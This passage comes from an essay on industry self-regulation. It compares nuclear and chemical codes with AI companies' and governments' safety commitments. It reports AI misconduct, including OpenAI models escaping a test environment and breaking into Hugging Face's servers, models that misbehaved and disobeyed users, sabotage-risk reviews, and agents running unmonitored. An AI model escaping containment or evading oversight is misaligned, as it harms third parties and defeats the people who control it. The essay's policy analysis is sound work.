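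All this is backed by the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close a plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy them, so INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the utility submitted a plan to restart, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the utility's top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

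People who know the system disagree about which part matters most. Claims Journal (2010) credited the chief executives' involvement and the private reviews, and discounted federal authority and penalties. King and Lenox give more weight to the regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case supports both views, because the regulator stopped the plant and the other utilities helped force out its managers. Those utilities might have had less influence, though, over a company whose reactors were still running.

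INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 a typical plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. The improvement is large, but every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. A plant that runs more of the time also earns more, so these figures are not evidence that utilities gave up profit for safety.

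The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have severe corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel, and INPO itself traced this to a weak safety culture, which its evaluations are meant to detect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on the industry for its money. Outsiders cannot easily check how rigorous the inspections are, because INPO keeps its reports confidential. This confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but the public has to take the ratings on trust. In 1991, however, Congress's audit office, GAO, found no evidence that the regulator, the NRC, was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

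Nuclear power is also an unusually favourable case for self-regulation. King and Lenox point out that INPO has few members and that regulation limited competition between them. The National Commission added that reactors stay in one place and use a few designs, whereas oil companies drill in changing locations with technology they want to keep from rivals. It still recommended a similar institute for oil, but insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, whose lobbyists had opposed stricter safety rules.

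### ISO 14001 and the Global Compact

Two codes that cover many industries allow a rough comparison of programmes with and without audits. ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management from the International Organization for Standardization. To be certified, a facility must have a system for managing its environmental effects and let outside auditors examine that system. It need not meet any particular level of emissions or publish the audit. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) called such a programme a "weak sword" because it has audits but no public disclosure.

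One study found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than others did. Michael Toffel reached the same result in 2006 with a different method, and Vidovic and colleagues regard these as the two most systematic studies. A 2005 study by King and others found no such improvement.

This is puzzling, because the chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, yet certification had no measurable effect on its members' emissions. The reason may be that facilities chose to adopt ISO 14001, many of them probably because their managers already meant to improve, while Responsible Care's members had to accept audits or leave. Potoski and Prakash, and separately Toffel, tried to correct for such differences, but managers' intentions are hard to correct for fully. If intentions are the explanation, audits help willing firms show what they are doing and have little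 effect on the rest.

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, requires firms to endorse ten general principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report each year on their progress. It removes firms that fail to report, but it does not audit firms or verify their reports. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on costlier and more fundamental ones. The title refers to the blue of the UN flag, which firms can display without changing much.

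### When firms keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government that they would police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had poor compliance records.

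The finding about threats resembles crowding out, but regulators presumably threaten the firms they trust least, so some of the threatened facilities may never have intended to comply. The finding about surveillance is easier to interpret. A manager who wants to spend money on compliance can argue for it more easily if inspectors are likely to visit and competitors face the same costs. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on coercing the few that would otherwise free-ride.

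| Code | Who checks | What they check | What a failing firm could lose | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The firm itself | Progress on listed practices | Membership, in theory | No cut in pollution; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Outside auditors | Management systems | Certification and membership | No detectable further change |
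| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Management systems | The certificate | Mixed, with some evidence of lower emissions |
| Global Compact | Nobody | Whether the firm has reported | Its place on the list | Mostly superficial improvement |
| INPO | Its own staff and engineers from other utilities | How the plant is run | Standing among peers, cheap insurance and, through the regulator, permission to operate | Large improvement, with no comparison group |

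Audits alone do not explain the pattern in the table. INPO's inspectors look at the conduct the code is meant to change, and a utility loses something it values if the result is bad. Responsible Care's auditors look at management systems, and the association has been reluctant to punish members. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article by the Tuck School of Business, King lists features that effective programmes share, including impartial checks, outside pressure from campaigners or government, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care needed such a forum once the law had caught up with its rules.

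Bodies that an industry does not control can also put pressure on its firms. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley studied environmental ratings of thousands of public companies and found that the ratings affected both the rated companies and their peers, according to The Society Pages. Ratings can affect firms that would never join a code, but only if the raters can find out what those firms are doing.

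A code can also do harm if the government treats it as a reason to withdraw. The National Commission describes how American electric utilities resisted regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan for managing it, after which the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

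## What has moved AI companies to keep safety commitments

Researchers could check chemical firms' promises against a public register of emissions. No such register exists for AI companies, so most of the evidence on whether they keep their safety commitments comes from what they choose to publish. Those publications are enough to establish who promised what and when, but outsiders would seldom know if a company published a good policy and then didn't follow it.

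### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reporting publicly on what the models can do. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

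Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They judged each of the 16 companies on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

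On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met 13. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 per cent, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

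The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated images and audio, is misleading because companies that made neither received full scores. Palantir, for example, met 11 of the 30 indicators, but four of those were for marking content it did not produce. Without those four, it met 7 of 26, or 27 per cent instead of 37 per cent.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well could score low because it sensibly says little about how it does so. The study also does not compare the companies' practices before and after they signed, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anything.

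In Wang and colleagues' assessment, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The forum publishes technical advice on carrying out such commitments, so its members may have influenced one another. But they are also the largest developers, and they have the most staff to write reports and the most to fear from regulation. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House attracted the better performers first, whereas Responsible Care had attracted the more polluting firms.

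### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had reached twenty by February 2025.

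Days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, later counted twelve companies with published policies. Six signatories had published no such policy, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM and Samsung had published related documents.

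For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to early June. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

| Seoul signatory | First framework | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ | C |
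| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before Seoul | C | C |
| Meta | February 2025 | D | D+ |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | D | F |
| Z.ai | None | D | D− |
| Mistral | None | Not graded | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so among these seven companies the promise can explain at most the frameworks of Meta and xAI. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, the summit in France, which suggests that the deadline mattered. xAI had only a draft ready by the summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and was publicly criticised in May. It published the final version on 20 August 2025, eighteen days after the European Union's legal duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect. That timing suggests that the law influenced xAI more than the criticism did,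 though one case could easily be a coincidence.

A company can also have a framework that doesn't determine its decisions. The experts found no procedure at xAI connecting its risk thresholds to release decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### Pledges to pause

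The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause even if competitors did not with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. Companies set such conditions because one that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals without making them any safer.

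In the threshold model of norm cascades, a company's threshold is the number of others that must pause before it will. A company that pledges unconditionally to pause has a threshold of 0. If each of four companies will pause only after the other three have, every threshold is 3 and nobody starts, even if all four would prefer that everyone stopped. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the proposals depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on verifiable terms, and no company committed to going first.

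One of the experts blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", but OpenAI had loosened its own pledge about ten months earlier, so Anthropic cannot have started the trend. Each departure probably made the next less embarrassing, as when Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. They may have been imitating one another or responding to the same large customer.

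### Acts that cost the company something

The retreat on pausing is hard to explain by persuasion, because company leaders were expressing more concern about the risks in the same period. Still, a person can believe that a risk is serious and also that one company stopping by itself would not reduce it. An action that a company took at its own expense would be better evidence of conviction.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. The refusal is hard to explain commercially, although it may have pleased employees and other customers. It gave Anthropic little control over uses the company had allowed. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did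 not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A general release would have earned Anthropic more money, at least at first.

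Anthropic also had commercial reasons for restraint. A customer who used the model to attack a bank could have exposed the company to lawsuits and government action. Announcing a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and the selected organizations were potential large customers. The working attacks suggest that the danger was more than marketing. But when rivals' models cannot do the same things, a company can hold its model back for a while without losing many customers to them.

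Anthropic held the model back for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could have waited because it believed the model was dangerous and wanted to reduce the danger first, or because it was managing its liability. The delay would be stronger evidence of persuasion if a competitor had been about to sell an equally capable model.

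*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more recent example. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The timing fits persuasion, since this costly step followed new evidence. But a model that disobeys its users is also a bad product, so the companies would have had a reason to fix it even if they cared only about sales.

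### Rankings and peers

Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, one company's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. If public grades moved companies, grades should have risen. But part of the decline may come from the grading, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use and a new expert had joined the panel. Human rights scores had the same problem when monitors became stricter.

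Companies responded differently. Meta answered the institute's survey, published a fuller framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth to seventh. A low grade seems to matter little to a company that does not see the graders or the higher-ranked companies as its peers.

The timing better supports the influence of peers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within eight months of one another, before the Seoul promise existed or any law required a framework. Outside review then spread similarly. In October 2025, Anthropic published a METR review alongside its own assessment (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their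 companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

Imitation is only one explanation for this. Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how those rivals handle problems such as monitoring. Someone who copies a monitoring method because it works has been persuaded by evidence, or has at least learned from it. Cotra says the published reports usually lack the practical detail that would make them really useful, so it is easier to copy a report's form than the practice behind it.

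### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, so its reviews are the best available test of whether outside scrutiny changes conduct. In March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers (METR, 2026). Anthropic had revised the report between 11 February and 3 March, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match the revision.

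Two months later METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the same model, or a weaker one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR again expected the public text to change.

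Correcting a report is a real response to criticism, but it changed what Anthropic published, not how it trained or used its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the next report, from August, for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

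The November reviews concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public in August with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. It gave METR a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up had plausibly passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

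Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had revised the threshold since its previous report. A company that writes its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it can change the threshold or the judgment.

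On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The short interval suggests that the review had some influence. But Anthropic made the announcement in an amended filing for a sale of shares, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits, so material pressure explains the announcement at least as well.

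According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. Withholding it would protect Anthropic's lead and might also slow a dangerous race, so we cannot tell from the redactions which motive mattered. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

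Outside evaluators' access has nevertheless improved. The Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This is a change in conduct, and a fairly risky one for the company because critics can find things it would not have chosen to mention, though it can still end the arrangement.

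Anthropic itself disclosed some of the clearest evidence that it had not followed good practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists other disclosures, including that AI agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to publish these lapses. The classifier gap also shows that a safeguard can fail for nearly a year even at the company with the highest safety grade.

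### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act.

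Signing the code did not reliably predict how companies later behaved. Mistral signed, but a year later it had no public safety framework and the lowest grade in the index. This does not prove a breach, because the code requires a framework only for the most capable models and has companies send it to the regulator rather than publish it. Meta refused to sign but published a safety framework.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can therefore be penalised for breaking their own frameworks, which was not the case under the White House or Seoul commitments. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum is $600 million. If breaking a rule were worth $100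 million to that company, the maximum EU fine would deter it once the chance of punishment reached one in six, while a single Californian fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

The timing of the companies' safety frameworks gives some support to material pressure as an explanation. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California could impose its smaller penalties from January 2026, but the European Commission could not fine these developers until that August. The companies may still have made earlier updates because they expected European fines, just as governments that depended on the United States avoided starting nuclear programmes because they foresaw sanctions. The main evidence against this explanation is that the three leading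 companies had frameworks before either law applied, though they may have hoped to influence the coming laws.

California's law could also lead companies to promise less, because it penalizes them for breaking their own promises. There is little evidence that it has done so. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause within two months of the law taking effect, but companies cited competition as the reason for such changes, and OpenAI had loosened its pledge before the California legislature passed the law.

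### Lawsuits and the Commerce Department

Quicker changes have followed lawsuits, though on a narrower subject. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed safeguards over time. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. The case also attracted a great deal of publicity, so status pressure could have produced this response, and the introduction of the controls does not show that they protect anyone.

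Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. As Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The suits are too recent to show much effect on conduct. But they show that a company can be sued over safety claims it cannot support, and that risk might make companies more careful with their products or only with their wording.

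On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, citing national security. The department acted faster than any court had, and no company had ever taken a leading model off the market because of a voluntary commitment. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

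The order is strong evidence that material pressure can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that such pressure makes companies keep safety commitments. Anthropic had held back the earlier model and released Fable 5 with safeguards, but the department still ordered the withdrawal. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request. Other companies probably learned to consult Washington before a launch, which they could do without keeping any of the promises in their published frameworks.

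## What could move governments to keep AI safety obligations

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw its models because Anthropic operates under American law. Nobody has that kind of power over the American or Chinese government. If either promises to test dangerous models or report accidents, other states will have to hold it to that promise through persuasion, acculturation or weaker material pressure.

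States and firms have promised very little on AI safety so far. In most of the declarations since 2023, companies are asked to act and governments mainly to cooperate, so researchers have hardly any record of compliance to study. Any forecast has to rely on evidence from other fields, above all human rights.

### How far the human rights evidence carries over

Unsafe AI can do great harm to other states, whereas torture within a country does them little. In July 2026, two OpenAI models were taking a hacking test in an environment without direct internet access. They escaped it and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese Communist Party website, compares the models to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's desk. Models could break into a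 foreign government's servers in the same way.

Other states therefore have a direct reason to enforce AI safety rules. But *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a state with weaker rules may gain a competitive edge, which gives every state a reason to relax its own. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) adds that national regulators have limited ability and will to control how their decisions affect other countries.

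The leading developers are in the United States and China, which are also the states best able to resist punishment. The expected commercial and military gains are far larger than anything a government gets from mistreating prisoners. Violations may also be harder to detect, because a torture victim may survive to tell a campaigner, whereas only the developer's staff would know about a skipped safety test.

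Suppose two powers each decide whether to test dangerous models before using them. A power that skips the tests while its rival keeps testing gains a lead worth 30, and the rival loses 30. If either skips the tests, both face the same expected harm from an accident. The table shows the result for one power, depending on how large it believes that harm is.

| | Believed harm of 20 | Believed harm of 50 |
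|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0 | 0 |
| It skips, its rival tests | 10 | −20 |
| It tests, its rival skips | −50 | −80 |
| Both skip | −20 | −50 |

If both believe the harm is 20, each does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, and both end up at −20. If both believe it is 50, each prefers to test if its rival does, but would skip if its rival skipped. Persuading both that the harm is 50 can therefore make an agreement possible, but each side also needs a way to check that the other is testing. Human rights are easier in this respect, because a government that becomes convinced that torture is wrong can stop without waiting for anyone else.

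### Reports, dialogues and the *Qiushi* essay

The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, was meant to give governments a common body of evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, about a hundred experts contributed, and thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated advisers. It described what researchers knew about the risks of general-purpose AI and recommended no policies. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel, which Secretary-General António Guterres described as giving all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

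By Checkel's conditions, a report is unlikely to persuade a minister, who can't argue with it and may never have met the people who wrote it. Reports probably have more influence indirectly, by giving a government's own experts an authoritative source to cite.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more like the Strasbourg working party on nationality. Since October 2023, small groups of Chinese and Western scientists have met for a few days at a time and issued joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. One of the signatories, Xue Lan, advises China's State Council. Each side includes people whom the other respects, but most of the scientists who attend are already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. They then also have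 to convince their governments, in settings that outsiders know little about.

In November 2026 the same worry appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in the blog post *Trump on superintelligence*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that the essay does not call for slowing down.

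The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. 青原 recommends that states build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. None of these concerns loss of control. The essay does call for safety red lines, as the scientists had in Beijing, but Chinese officials also speak of red lines for farmland, so the shared phrase is weak evidence of persuasion. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing accepted a burdensome limit on its own developers.

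The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China, but that policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks. Beijing's own AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

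American companies would be poor at persuading Beijing, because they gain if China slows down. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry. 钟言 accepted the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI can escape control and that the United States pays too little attention to safety. Evidence of danger is easy to accept when it reflects badly on a rival, so how Chinese officials treat a similar failure at a Chinese company will be better evidence of what they believe.

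### The June 2026 executive order

The American government sought more oversight of AI after a model demonstrated dangerous abilities. On returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement but works much like licensing in practice.

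The demonstration came first, by about two months. Several of Checkel's conditions for persuasion also held. The situation was new, officials could hear about it in private, and an American company was describing a threat to American systems. But this administration already had a settled dislike of AI regulation, which does not fit Checkel's conditions. If it changed course anyway, new facts can apparently overcome such beliefs when the danger is to a government's own country.

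But we would expect the same order from a government that only wanted to protect its networks, or to see a powerful hacking tool before anyone else did. Officials could learn that models were dangerous without accepting any duty to other countries. The order gives the government access but doesn't oblige it to stop anything. In *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), The Information reported that the administration was still withholding the details in early November, so it is hard to say what standard, if any, the officials apply. Delaying a profitable American model because it endangers mainly foreigners would be much better evidence that Washington has accepted a norm.

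Britain is a more convincing case of persuasion. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) traces this view to conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the government's AI Security Institute, which had briefed him by letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham spoke privately with experts, some of whom work for his government, about a subject on which few politicians have firm beliefs.

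A cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, probably carried out with AI tools, will have made the message easier to accept. Britain has also given up rather little for Burnham's new conviction. The budget included £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and protection for public services. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

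### Who signs and who refuses

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the first summit declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Each later meeting drew a different group of countries. The table shows three governments' positions on the main texts.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
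| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 to 9 countries | Did not sign | Did not sign | On the longer list |

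The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only AI summit declarations that both the United States and China have signed, and they required almost nothing of either country. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The American position depends partly on elections, since the Biden administration signed the declarations from the first two summits and the Trump administration has decided whether to sign the later ones.

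*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), from September 2026, calls for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the signatories. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 signatory countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

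The September call had the support of about a tenth of the world's states, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a norm usually needs to reach a tipping point. The New Delhi declaration easily passed a third, but its number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a norm because the text requires so little. The September call also lacked both of the states that Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical, since testing rules cannot achieve their purpose if most of the leading developers fall outside them.

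Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six signatory countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the text remains open to new signatories, which probably explains the difference. All of the first six except France had signed the September call, so the Paris Call mostly brought together governments that already agreed.

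Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed it. Developers promise only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", whereas the September call was for mandatory testing. Linos and Pegram's work on the Paris Principles suggests that such optional wording will change little. Some other promises are firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training, and governments commit to confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation. Employees may be the only witnesses to a skipped test, so the promise of confidential channels could matter more than anything else in the text. Outsiders can also easily check whether a government has created such a channel.

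Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would go to the G20, the group of major economies that Britain chairs in 2027. It has four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of both Washington and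 Beijing. The G20 has the advantage of including both, but it works by consensus, so either can insist on weaker wording. The United States has also shown that it can tolerate isolation there. It stayed away from the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it.

### The audiences that Washington and Beijing care about

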